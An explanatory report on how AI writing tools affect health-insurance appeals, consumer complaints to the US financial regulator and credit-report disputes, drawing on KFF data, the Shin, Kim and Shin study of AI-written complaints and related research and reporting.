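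Money Talks News' *Mark Cuban Says Big-Company CEOs Let Health Plans Deny Workers’ Care* lists the deadlines for appealing a denial. Employer plans must allow at least 180 days to file an internal appeal. They generally must decide within 30 days if the patient has not yet had the treatment, 60 days if she has, and 72 hours if the case is urgent. After a final refusal, she generally has four months to request an external review. The reviewer must decide within 45 days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, and the insurer must accept the decision.

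Federal law required Anderson's insurer, Molina, to treat her emergency hospital care as in-network, but for a year Molina refused to pay, at one point arguing that the stay had needed authorisation. "I can't get anyone to resolve it," she told reporters. A tool that only writes letters would have been of limited use to her, because the hospital and the insurer also had to sort out their records with each other.

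### How appeal tools work

Counterforce Health, Claimable and Fight Health Insurance use AI to help patients appeal denials. Counterforce Health is free. The programmer Holden Karau built Fight Health Insurance. The tools use the denial letter, the patient's medical details, insurance rules and clinical evidence to draft an appeal for the patient to check.

Appeals can also draw on earlier decisions. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that requires an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI. If a California regulator has overturned such a denial before, the model can reuse the regulator's reasoning. This is more promising than asking a general chatbot for a precedent, because the decision is real. The patient still has to check that the earlier case resembles their own.

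In September 2026, Claimable helped Donald Grant, a psychologist in California, write an appeal to UnitedHealthcare. He wanted the insurer to cover an out-of-network surgeon for urgent spinal surgery at the in-network rate. The letter ran to eleven pages, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top*.

The appeal letter's central argument was that UnitedHealthcare had no in-network surgeon with comparable qualifications. The letter also made the appeal harder to dismiss by invoking the 72-hour deadline and demanding a named reviewer, certified in the right specialty, who had played no part in the first denial. It asked for the complete claim file and told the insurer to preserve its internal records, which implied a possible lawsuit. Grant also copied in the head of the company whose health plan was paying for his care. The appeal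 was still unresolved when the newsletter published its account.

In many large health plans, the employer pays the claims and hires an insurer to run the plan. Grant's last step was shrewd because the insurer has a reason to listen to a client that could take its business elsewhere. But this works partly because few patients do it, since a chief executive who received a hundred such letters a week would probably have someone else read them.

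All this makes an appeal more expensive for the insurer to answer. Specialists' time is expensive, and the insurer usually has to pay for an external review as well, so it might approve a $300 test without being persuaded that the patient needs it. A review costs little compared with surgery priced at tens of thousands of dollars, so a reversal in those cases is better evidence that the appeal had merit.

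### How often appeals succeed

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the latest full figures for marketplace plans, the individual policies sold under the Affordable Care Act. Insurers selling through HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19% of the total. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of them.

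The 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, cover prior authorisation and come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The 2025 figures come from a KFF analysis reported by MedCity News (2026).

| Type of denial | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |
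| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2025 | Low | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care prior authorisation, 2025 | Low | 47% |
| Federal marketplace prior authorisation, 2025 | Low | 43% |

The 34% is approximate. KFF says insurers upheld 66% of the denials that patients appealed, but its totals give 63%, perhaps because the government withholds very small numbers. The apparent fall in Medicare Advantage from 80.7% to 67% may not be real. The 2024 rate includes partial reversals, and the 2025 figures come from metrics that insurers published under newer federal rules, described in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*.

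A tool's success rate therefore means little unless the vendor says what kind of denial the tool handles. A rate of 70% would be about twice the usual rate for marketplace claims, but below average for Medicare Advantage in 2024. A vendor could also raise its rate by counting simple paperwork corrections as successful appeals.

The 0.3% figure makes patients look more passive than they are. Many of the 85 million denials were for administrative reasons, and some of those claims were paid after the doctor filed a new one. Surveys, by contrast, cover denials that people noticed and remember. Unell cites a 2026 Commonwealth Fund survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance, in which 21% reported a denial in their family in the past year and about half of those appealed. In a 2022 survey by the political scientist Miranda Yaver, 52% of people who appealed said they had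 won, according to IBTimes UK's *Health Insurance Denied Your Claim*.

Marketplace patients requested external review even less often, at least 5,881 times in 2024, or about once for every 14,000 denials. KFF couldn't calculate how many requests succeeded, but it cites a four-state study in which reviewers overturned almost half of all the denials they considered, and 30% of those for cancer genetic tests. These decisions are better evidence of merit than the results of internal appeals, because the reviewer saves nothing by overturning a denial.

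### If more people appealed

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, and about 3.6 million of those denials went unappealed. The 80% success rate for appeals can't be assumed to apply to these denials, which probably include many weaker cases. People are more likely to appeal when a doctor is outraged on their behalf or the insurer has made an obvious mistake.

Suppose that insurers deny 1,000 requests, and that 100 patients appeal and 80 of them win. A free tool then persuades another 300 to try, with a 40% chance each:

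| | Appeals | Wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would have appealed anyway | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| People who appeal because of the tool | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Everyone | 400 | 200 | 50% |

The success rate falls from 80% to 50%, but two and a half times as many patients get their treatment. If the new appellants were the tool's only users, its 40% success rate would look poor next to the old 80%, even though none of its 120 winners would have appealed without it. The number of extra wins is a better measure of a service like this than the success rate, but it is harder to determine.

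The rate might fall less than this, because some people with strong cases don't appeal when they are too ill or don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials that patients or their doctors appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and four in five appeals still succeeded. That is encouraging, but nearly nine in ten denials went unappealed in 2024.

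Insurers would also adapt. They could prepare one standard defence for thousands of similar appeals, which might defeat some good appeals along with the weak ones.

### Automation by insurers and hospitals

Insurers use automated systems to process claims, and the public knows little about how they work. The federal government's WISeR pilot is testing AI in prior authorisation for certain services in traditional Medicare. One contractor in Washington state approved 47% of requests in the early months, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*, which summarises a paper by an advocacy group opposed to the pilot. Across traditional Medicare in 2024, reviewers approved about 77% of prior authorisation requests. The pilot covers different services, so the gap doesn't prove that AI made the decisions harsher.

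The same paper describes patent filings by subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group for software that could request prior authorisation, deny the request, appeal the denial and then review the appeal. It notes that a patent doesn't mean anyone uses the system. If an insurer did automate its reviews, a long letter would be much less of a burden to it. Grant's demand for a named specialist would then matter more, because the insurer would still have to pay for that person's time. Some states have passed laws to keep a human involved in denials, which would have a similar effect.

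Hospitals often side with patients against insurers because they want the insurer to pay, even though they oppose patients in billing disputes. They often lose to insurers despite having more experience than patients. In 2025, providers overturned only 42.1% of clinical denials, according to data from the consultancy Kodiak Solutions in TechTarget's *FinThrive bets AI can prevent denials with new product*.

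FinThrive, which sells billing software to hospitals, has introduced a tool that predicts which claims an insurer will reject, so that staff can fix them first. In a 2025 survey by Experian Health, 14% of healthcare finance leaders said they used AI to reduce denials. Among those who had AI tools, 69% reported fewer denials or more success when they resubmitted claims. These results are users' own impressions, and Experian Health sells such tools.

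Correcting a claim in advance saves the patient from having to appeal. It also removes some of the appeals that are easiest to win, so the appeal success rate could fall even as fewer patients are wrongly refused.

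## AI-written complaints to the US financial regulator

Insurers and hospitals don't publish the letters they receive, so nobody can count how many AI-written appeals succeed. For complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) runs a public database that shows what many consumers wrote and how the company responded. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, used it to find out whether people who write with a language model get better results. Unlike the vendors' success rates, their study compares AI users with other people who complained through the same system.

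### How a complaint reaches a company

The CFPB mostly passes complaints on and leaves the decision to the company. A consumer describes what happened and what she would consider a fair resolution. The CFPB staff check that the complaint is complete and send it to the company through a secure website. According to the CFPB's *Your company's role in the complaint process*, the company has 15 calendar days to respond, or up to 60 if its first response isn't final. The consumer can then review and comment on the response.

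The company also chooses the category for its response. The CFPB's *Company Portal Manual* (2015) defines relief as something "objective, measurable, and verifiable" that the company gives as a direct result of handling the complaint. Monetary relief must have a dollar amount. Non-monetary relief includes correcting a credit record, stopping debt-collection calls and reopening an account. A company that gives neither can close the complaint with an explanation. It can also return a complaint without a substantive answer, for example if it suspects fraud.

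Relief doesn't prove that the consumer was right. A bank that refunds a valid $35 fee to keep a customer happy still reports monetary relief.

The chance of relief depends heavily on the product, as the 2025 figures in CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) show:

| Product | Monetary relief | Non-monetary relief | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | Under 1% | 37% | 53% |
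| Credit or consumer reporting | 0.02% | 40% | 51% |
| Debt collection | 0.1% | 23% | 66% |
| Credit card | 12% | 19% | 63% |
| Checking or savings account | 10% | 5% | 83% |

Credit reporting made up 88% of the complaints the CFPB received that year, so a successful complaint usually means a changed credit report rather than a refund. Across all products, companies reported paying about $105 million, or $18 for each complaint the CFPB sent them. The CFPB has not verified those amounts.

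Giving relief to get rid of a complaint saves a company only the time it would have spent investigating, because it still has to write a response. The company may worry more about attracting the regulator's attention, since, according to the 2015 manual, the CFPB uses late responses and consumers' feedback to help decide which complaints to investigate.

### Finding the AI-written complaints

Shin and colleagues analysed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024, all from consumers who had agreed to make their written accounts public. A commercial detection program estimated the probability that AI had helped write each complaint. The researchers labelled a complaint "Likely-AI" only if that probability was at least 99%.

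Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, almost no complaints met that threshold. By March 2024, 9.8% did, despite a brief dip around January. The share at first rose fastest in postal areas where more residents speak a language other than English at home, but by 2024 AI use had spread fairly evenly.

Georgetown Law's criticism of AI detectors, made in response to Shah and Levy's study of court filings, has less force here. People sent polished letters and copied templates long before ChatGPT, and the program rarely flagged them. A second commercial detector agreed with it 94.1% of the time. But the low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many AI-written complaints the program missed. A complaint might well have scored below 99% if its sender had rewritten half of ChatGPT's draft, so 9.8% probably underestimates the share of people who used AI.

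The program also can't identify who used the AI. If a credit repair company wrote a complaint with ChatGPT, the result would reflect the company's experience as well as the chatbot's writing.

### The raw gap

Among complaints submitted after ChatGPT's release, 49.3% of the Likely-AI group obtained relief, compared with 39.9% of those that scored 5% or less, which the researchers treated as human-written. With 244,407 complaints in the comparison, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap of 9.4 percentage points.

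But AI users may have differed from other people in ways that affect relief, such as complaining about different products or keeping better records. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), which examined 113,424 CFPB complaints to see what kinds of text brought a timely response, describes a similar problem. If companies treat minority customers worse, and those customers tend to write about particular topics, the topics can appear to cause the worse treatment.

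When Shin and colleagues controlled for the month and about 200 types of issue, AI-written complaints were still more likely to get relief, but by a smaller margin. For a complaint that would otherwise have a 40% chance of relief, the advantage works out to about 5 percentage points. Nearly half of the raw gap therefore seems to come from what people complained about and when.

### Postal areas as a substitute for chance

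The ideal test would randomly choose which consumers could use ChatGPT. The two groups would then differ only by chance, so any large gap in relief would come from the tool. Shin and colleagues couldn't do this, so they looked for an instrumental variable, which is something that made people more likely to use AI but didn't otherwise affect the company's decision.

They chose two characteristics of the consumer's postal area. One was the share of households with internet access, since people need a connection to use ChatGPT. The other was the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, since help with written English is more useful to them. Both measures came from 2017–2021 surveys, conducted before ChatGPT existed.

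In the first of two steps, the researchers predicted the chance that each complaint was AI-written, using the two area characteristics along with the month, state, product, issue and local income, education and employment. Some people used AI despite a low predicted chance. The difference between the prediction and the detector's result, called the residual, stands in for unmeasured reasons for using AI, such as difficulty with writing.

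In the second step, they estimated how much AI use raised the chance of relief for people with the same residual, controlling for the complaint's meaning with 384 numbers that a language model had calculated from the text. The estimate was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9. If that is right, about one in 14 or 15 people who used AI got relief they would otherwise have missed.

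The method fails if internet access or home language affects relief in some other way. For instance, companies might be less generous to customers in areas with many immigrants. Shin and colleagues tested for this in 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was available, when any such effect should still have appeared. They found no statistically significant relationship between either characteristic and relief.

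### Why the estimate is below the raw gap

The residual was linked to a lower chance of relief. Among people with similar complaints from similar areas, those who chose AI would have done worse than average without it. This seems to imply that the raw gap understates the benefit of AI, yet the final estimate is lower than the raw gap. The steps in between explain why:

| Comparison | Advantage of AI-written complaints |
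|---|---|
| All complaints | 9.4 points |
| Same month and type of issue | About 5 points |
| Further controls, and a correction for hidden differences | 6.9 points |

AI users more often complained about issues, or in months, where relief was common, which inflated the raw gap of 9.4 points. Adjusting for issue and month reduced the advantage to about 5 points. But among people with otherwise similar complaints, those who used AI had worse prospects of relief to begin with, which concealed some of the benefit. Correcting for this raised the estimate, but it remained below 9.4 points.

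Shin and colleagues conclude that AI acts as an "equalizer" for people who would struggle to make their case alone. This fits the early growth in areas with more non-English speakers. But the residual doesn't show why these people had worse prospects. They may have had good claims but trouble expressing them, or they may have had weaker claims, as *The New Pro Se* suggests of some people who sue with a chatbot's help. If their claims were weak, the extra relief is less clearly a benefit.

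### How much the postal areas can show

The confidence interval is surprisingly narrow given how little AI use varies with internet access across postal areas. Suppose 80% of households have internet access in one area and 90% in another, and the areas are otherwise alike. If 5% of complaints from the first area are AI-written, the study's estimates imply about 5.4% for the second. If AI adds 7 percentage points to the chance of relief, the second area's overall relief rate would be only about 0.03 points higher.

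Chance differences are much larger than that. Splitting all 244,407 complaints into two equal groups at random would typically produce relief rates about 0.2 points apart. The postal areas alone therefore can't have estimated the benefit to within 2 points. Much of the precision, and much of the evidence that AI users had worse prospects, must come from the model's assumptions about the mathematical relationship between AI use and everything else.

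The test on earlier complaints has the same weakness. It found no relationship between internet access and relief before ChatGPT, but it can rule out only a large one. Within its margin of error, a 10-point difference in internet access could have changed relief by a few tenths of a point, around ten times the effect the researchers needed to isolate.

In another of the study's checks, the relief rate rose 5.7 percentage points more after ChatGPT's release in areas where AI-written complaints eventually appeared than in areas where they never did. Shin and colleagues take this as support, but the difference is too big for AI-written complaints alone to explain. Even if AI wrote one in five complaints in those areas and raised the chance of relief for each by 7 points, the overall rate would rise by only 1.4 points. Something else must have improved there too, so the check may even count against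 the study's conclusion.

The authors were more cautious in their working paper, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023). In its February 2025 revision, they wrote that the method suggests a causal link but can't capture every hidden difference between complaints.

The controls listed in the main tables also omit the company, though they include the product and issue. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) studied 176,942 complaints about bank accounts and found that the company's identity predicted its response far better than the issue did. Bank of America typically gave money in 30% to 50% of cases, while Capital One generally did so in fewer than 15%.

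Differences of this size could produce a gap like the one Shin and colleagues found even if AI had no effect. Suppose one company gives relief to 60% of complainants and another to 30%. If two-thirds of AI users complain about the first company and two-thirds of everyone else complain about the second, 50% of AI users and 40% of everyone else will get relief. There is no particular reason to expect such an uneven split, but a comparison within each company would rule out this explanation.

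AI could also help consumers by getting their complaints past filtering software, even if readers find the letters no clearer. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that the CFPB has acknowledged that credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and that consumers may use ChatGPT to draft complaints when this happens. A chatbot can get past the filter by wording the same complaint differently each time. It is uncertain how much this affected the study, because the CFPB doesn't publish complaints that companies return as suspected fraud or the work of an unauthorised third party.

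### Same facts, better presentation

Shin and colleagues also ran three online experiments that avoid most of these problems. They took real complaints, had ChatGPT edit them, and asked people to imagine they handled complaints for a company. Each participant read five complaints about different events and rated how likely they would be to offer money, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). Because the researchers randomly assigned which version each participant saw, the writer's background and the strength of the claim couldn't explain the difference in ratings.

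The team first ran three pilot studies. In one, 212 people were more interested in using AI to improve a complaint's clarity, coherence and professionalism than its assertiveness or politeness. The researchers then had ChatGPT edit 20 complaints three times each, once for each of the three preferred qualities. Another 490 people rated the edited versions higher than the originals on all three qualities, whichever one ChatGPT had aimed to improve. The average professionalism rating, for example, rose from 4.16 to about 5.9.

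| Experiment | Participants | Versions compared | Increase on the 7-point scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 members of the public | Originals and all three kinds of edit | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 2 | 303 graduates with experience in finance | Same as in experiment 1 | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| 3 | 406 people with experience in finance | Originals and clearer versions of similar length | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

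The researchers call this the presentation effect. The events, amounts and dates were supposed to stay the same, so the extra generosity came from how the complaint was written. The third experiment also matched length, because a longer letter might seem more serious. The effect was smaller but still statistically significant. Length may have contributed to the earlier results, but the third experiment also used different complaints and tested only edits for clarity, which had raised ratings by 0.26 in the first experiment.

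The 0.31-point increase from ChatGPT's editing was more than half the average difference in ratings between real complaints that won money and those that didn't. That difference comes from another pilot study, in which 216 people rated 108 complaints from before ChatGPT's release. Half of the complaints had won the consumer money, and these scored about half a point higher on average.

The same pilot shows that the experiments differ greatly from a real complaints department. Its participants gave the unsuccessful complaints an average rating of 4.20, slightly above the middle of the scale, although the companies had paid nothing. The participants had no real money at stake, which made it easy to be generous. Real staff can also look up the customer's account, and a fluent letter should matter less when the records contradict it.

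The experiments were also about monetary relief, while most relief in the CFPB database is non-monetary. A credit bureau deciding whether to delete a debt from someone's file is making a different kind of decision from a bank considering a refund. The experiments make it more believable that AI helped consumers in the database, but they can't confirm that the benefit was 6.9 points.

None of the experiments tested whether better writing leads to better decisions. A test would need complaints already known to be valid or invalid. If AI editing helped mainly the valid ones, it would be getting people what they were owed, but if it helped both equally, companies would just be paying more for well-written complaints. The database doesn't show which is true either, because neither the CFPB nor the researchers checked whether the published complaints were accurate.

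### When everyone writes well

Whether the benefit lasts depends on why good presentation works. A clear letter may help an employee notice that the bank charged the same fee twice. That benefit would survive if everyone used AI, because each letter would still be easier to understand. But an employee might also take a polished letter as a sign that the writer is capable and likely to pursue the dispute. Once anyone can produce such a letter in a minute, it no longer distinguishes the writer from other customers.

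If 40 out of 100 complaints now succeed, universal AI use might raise the number to 47 in the first case and leave it at 40 in the second. The experiments can't distinguish these outcomes because participants usually rated edited and unedited complaints in the same session, so the edited ones could stand out by comparison. Showing some people only edited complaints would help test whether the higher ratings persist.

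Companies may also become suspicious of complaints written with AI. Shin and colleagues cite research in which readers took a sender's concerns less seriously when AI had helped write the message, and some ombudsmen already regard AI-written complaints as a burden. The researchers think few companies were using AI detectors during the study, which ended in March 2024. They couldn't observe how employees' attitudes changed, because the public data don't identify who handled each complaint.

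Since then, the number of complaints to the CFPB has roughly doubled each year, from 1.7 million in 2023 to 6.6 million in 2025. Mass complaints about credit reports account for much of the growth, and the CFPB believes language models and AI agents are adding to the demands on companies. If a careful review took 15 minutes, companies would have needed about 750 full-time workers to review the roughly 6 million complaints the CFPB sent them in 2025, which gives them a reason to automate the work.

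Some company responses already look automatic. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) describes identical or nearly identical replies that the big three credit bureaus had each sent to many consumers, some more than 1,000 times. It also found that Experian was giving relief less often and returning more complaints without a substantive answer. A well-organised letter may not achieve much if the company sends everyone the same reply.

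It is harder to tell whether AI is making relief rarer. Wang and colleagues found that payouts on bank-account complaints had generally been falling since 2018, well before ChatGPT. Senator Elizabeth Warren said only 5% of all complaints had been closed with relief as of November 2025, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2026). The CFPB's figures for the full year imply about 37%, so the two counts presumably cover different complaints or periods. Neither count separates AI-written complaints from the rest.

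### When AI reads the complaint

Wang and colleagues' program can already predict which complaints will bring money. Given one complaint that did and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 78% of the time. It uses the complaint's text, the company's name and the consumer's state. A bank could use such a program to send promising complaints to its staff, but the program would be learning from past payouts. If the bank's employees used to favour polished letters, the program could keep ranking those letters higher after the employees had stopped favouring them.

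Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested how much a complaint's writing style affects the remedy an AI system chooses. He had language models rewrite real CFPB complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education levels, social classes and places. Three AI systems then chose between no action, non-monetary relief and money. On 1,000 complaints set aside for the final test, no group's style changed the chance of receiving money by more than half a percentage point. The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to changes in the facts, such as a documented bank error, than to style.

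This suggests that better presentation would help much less if an AI handled the complaint. But every version in Priest's main comparison was an AI rewrite, so his results don't show whether the systems would treat a polished letter differently from a consumer's rambling original. He also used general models with his own instructions, so a company's system might behave differently.

His results for individual complaints are less reassuring. Given two versions of the same complaint, a system made different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. In one comparison, the systems awarded money in only about 9% of cases, so differences that frequent matter. They mostly cancelled out across groups, but a person could still lose a refund because of how she worded her complaint.

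Consumers could exploit this inconsistency by having a chatbot reword a rejected complaint, which takes seconds, and submitting the new version in case it gets a different result. The CFPB's 2015 manual let companies reject a complaint as a duplicate only if it was a word-for-word copy. If that definition still applied, companies would have to answer each reworded complaint, and persistent people would have an advantage unrelated to the merits of their complaints.

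A company could reduce the influence of style by having AI rewrite all complaints in the same plain style before deciding them. Priest tried this with GPT-4o-mini, one of his three systems. The rewriting cut the differences linked to education and social class by 94% and 87%, while the system remained about as sensitive to the facts. But it reversed two of the differences in another system and didn't make decisions on individual complaints more consistent.

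Rewriting can also change the facts. Priest asked two other AI models to check a sample of the original rewrites. One flagged a significant factual change in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%, although the instructions had been to preserve every fact. Shin and colleagues also relied on ChatGPT to keep the facts unchanged, which is a reason for caution about the presentation effect. A consumer can check a chatbot's draft before sending it, but if the company rewrites her complaint, she may never see the version it uses.

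If companies did adopt a standard style, polishing a letter would help the consumer little, but a tool that asked for the date, the amount and proof of payment would still be useful. Shin and colleagues propose building AI writing help into the CFPB's complaint form, which would make it available to people who don't use chatbots. The agency seems to be moving in the other direction. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the CFPB has described its system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", appears to want fewer complaints, and has proposed cutting its complaints team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025.

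## Disputed card charges and credit-report entries

A bank can close a CFPB complaint with an explanation and pay nothing. But a US credit bureau must correct or delete a disputed entry it can't verify in time, and a merchant that doesn't respond in time to a disputed card payment usually forfeits the money. Both rules protect people whose claims are too small to justify hiring a lawyer, but they also reward anyone who can send disputes faster than the other side can check them.

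### How a credit-report dispute works

The three big US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on how people repay their debts. Lenders and debt collectors supply the information, and other lenders, landlords and insurers use it to judge applicants. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to contact both the bureau and the company that supplied the mistake.

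In *How to Resolve Issues in a Homebuyer’s Credit Report*, Sichelman recommends writing a dispute letter that lists each error with its account number, enclosing copies of supporting documents and sending everything by certified mail. He points out that consumers can do this themselves without paying anyone.

The bureau's duties are set by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, in the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*:

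1. Within five business days, the bureau must tell the company that supplied the entry about the dispute and pass on all relevant information from the consumer.
2. Within 30 days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must complete a reasonable investigation, free of charge. It can take up to 15 more days if the consumer sends relevant information during the first 30.
3. If the entry turns out to be wrong or incomplete, or the bureau can't verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it.
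4. Within five business days of finishing, the bureau must send the consumer the result and an updated report.

A lender may fail to verify an accurate entry because it has lost the paperwork or doesn't reply. The bureau then removes the entry from the consumer's report, though she still owes the money. The bureau can restore the entry later if the lender certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must then notify her.

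The law also makes it easy for a bureau to delete a disputed entry. If it does so within three business days, it can skip the notice to the lender and some of the later paperwork. But bureaus have a commercial reason not to delete every disputed entry, because lenders pay for files that include bad debts as well as good ones.

A bureau can end an investigation early if it reasonably decides that a dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, for instance because the consumer hasn't supplied enough information. It then has five business days to tell her why and what information it needs. If an investigation leaves the entry in place, she can add a short statement of her side to the file.

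### Using volume against the deadline

Credit-repair firms charge customers to challenge negative entries on their credit reports. Some of those entries are wrong, but National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports that firms often use automated systems to dispute any negative item, hoping to clog investigations and get accurate entries removed. Berry reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that, according to the CFPB, firms now do this with disputes mass-generated by AI.

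Suppose a lender misses the deadline for 3% of disputes, at random. One challenge to an accurate late payment would then have a 3% chance of removing it, but twelve separate challenges would have a 31% chance of succeeding at least once, even if none of the letters were persuasive. The bureau can stop this by rejecting repeated disputes as frivolous, but it may then also reject people who dispute again because the first investigation was careless.

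Credit bureaus have had few people to check disputes. TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million line items in 2021, according to ProPublica (2026). Handling every item by hand would have left them about half a minute for each. Software must have dealt with many of the items, and TransUnion says it has since added staff. Still, the figures help explain how a large volume of disputes could lead bureaus to leave errors in place or delete accurate entries.

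Letter-writing software adds to the volume of disputes, and a chatbot can reword each letter to get past the bureaus' filters. Neither the bureaus nor the CFPB publishes how many accurate entries have been removed this way, so it is uncertain how well the tactic works.

### False identity-theft reports

Claiming identity theft can be more effective than filing an ordinary dispute, because federal law requires credit bureaus to block fraudulent entries quickly once a victim supplies the necessary proof. This helps real victims, but it also gives other people an obvious incentive to make false claims.

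The clearest enforcement case predates the recent AI boom. In March 2022, the FTC announced an injunction against Turbo Solutions, a Texas company trading as Alex Miller Credit Repair. The government alleged that it took millions of dollars from consumers by falsely promising to remove negative information from their credit reports. According to Goodwin's *FTC Stops Alleged Credit Repair Scheme That Filed False Identify Theft Complaints* (2022), customers paid $1,500 upfront, and the company typically filed false identity-theft reports without their knowledge.

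The permanent injunction, published by the FTC, includes a finding that the defendants filed fake reports on the agency's identity-theft website "in numerous instances". It also mentions illegal advance fees and missing disclosures. The Department of Justice said an earlier order barred large or non-essential spending to preserve money for customers. The case shows that at least one firm used false reports in its business, but not how many of them succeeded.

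Other credit-repair cases concern promises to customers more than false disputes. In one, operators accused of falsely promising to remove all negative entries agreed to a $12 million settlement with the FTC, according to the National Law Review. The FTC also alleged that they recruited customers into a pyramid scheme to sell the service to others.

### Millions of complaints

Many people who fail to get an entry changed complain to the CFPB, and some go there first. The number of complaints about credit reporting has grown enormously:

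| Period | Credit-reporting complaints | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | More than 150,000 | CFPB |
| 2024 | More than 2 million | American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* |
| 2025 | 5.8 million | CFPB |
| Year to March 2026 | 5.1 million | SAN's *Gutted Consumer Financial Protection Bureau leaves some without credit help* |

The figure for the year to March 2026 may be lower only because counts from the public database leave out many complaints that the CFPB's annual total includes, such as those that companies return as suspected fraud. According to Mondaq's *Credit Reporting*, monthly complaints rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to a peak of more than 460,000 in October 2025.

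The CFPB counts a separate complaint for each company named in a submission, and a consumer can name up to four, so these totals can be higher than the number of people who complained. About 5.1 million of the 2025 complaints concerned the three big credit bureaus. If every submission had named all three, those complaints would have come from about 1.7 million submissions, and from fewer people if some submitted more than once.

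The growth is uneven across the country. CFPB figures show that Georgia sent about 29 times as many credit-reporting complaints per person as Vermont, but only about four times as many about checking and savings accounts. Credit problems may be more common in Georgia, but errors are unlikely to be 29 times as common. The pattern would make sense if credit-repair firms or social media advice had spread much further in some states than in others.

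The CFPB blames the rise in complaints on several overlapping causes: credit-repair firms, influencers who urge their followers to complain, AI tools that act for consumers, and new businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes. Complaints were already rising fast before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have started the trend, though it may have accelerated it.

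In WABI's *CFPB complaint portal changes spark debate over consumer access* (2026), a representative of the credit bureau industry said that as many as 95% of the complaints are not legitimate disputes. That is hard to reconcile with the bureaus' own responses. They reported closing 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before. If only 5% of the 5.1 million complaints about them were legitimate, that would be about 255,000. Either the bureaus gave relief on a huge number of illegitimate complaints or the 95% figure is much too high.

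Companies formally returned about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud in 2025, or 8% of those the CFPB sent them. One credit bureau, which the CFPB's report doesn't name, made more than 90% of these returns. Consumers often complain about the same entry to all three bureaus, so this one may have been quicker to suspect fraud, though it may also have received more fraudulent complaints.

### Real errors and weak investigations

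Credit reports contain enough mistakes to justify many disputes. In a 2012 FTC study, about 1,000 consumers checked their reports with expert help, and one in four found an error that might affect their credit score. One in five filed a dispute that got at least one report changed. Only about one in 20 saw their score change by more than 25 points, so most of the errors were minor. The study is old, but its design is useful because the researchers recruited consumers in general, not just people who had already complained.

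Credit-report errors can seriously harm some people. ProPublica describes Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. The loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible for it. She disputed the entry twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. When she sent another dispute by certified mail, TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it believed the letter had not come from her. She sued the bureaus in January 2026.

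A bureau's attempt to filter out credit-repair letters can go wrong, as it did in Sheppard's case. According to ProPublica, the CFPB and a House subcommittee both found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate concerns.

Wrongly deleting an entry from a credit report can also harm the consumer. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran, told ProPublica that a decade of mortgage payments had disappeared from his file, leaving his credit history too short for him to refinance his home or car.

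How often consumers get relief also depends on the bureau. ProPublica found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began falling in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October, while Equifax's showed no similar decline.

Regulation explains this difference better than a surge of bad complaints does, because all three bureaus face credit-repair firms and AI-written letters. In January 2025, Equifax agreed to pay $15 million and reform its dispute process under a CFPB order. That month the CFPB also sued Experian over how it investigates disputes, and Experian denies the allegations. CFPB staff had approved a similar case against TransUnion in 2024, but the agency never brought it. After the change of administration, the CFPB halted much of its other enforcement.

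There was an earlier drop in relief. According to the CFPB, the three bureaus reported relief for less than 2% of the complaints covered by a special reporting duty in 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. A drop this large in two years must reflect the bureaus' policies more than the quality of people's complaints.

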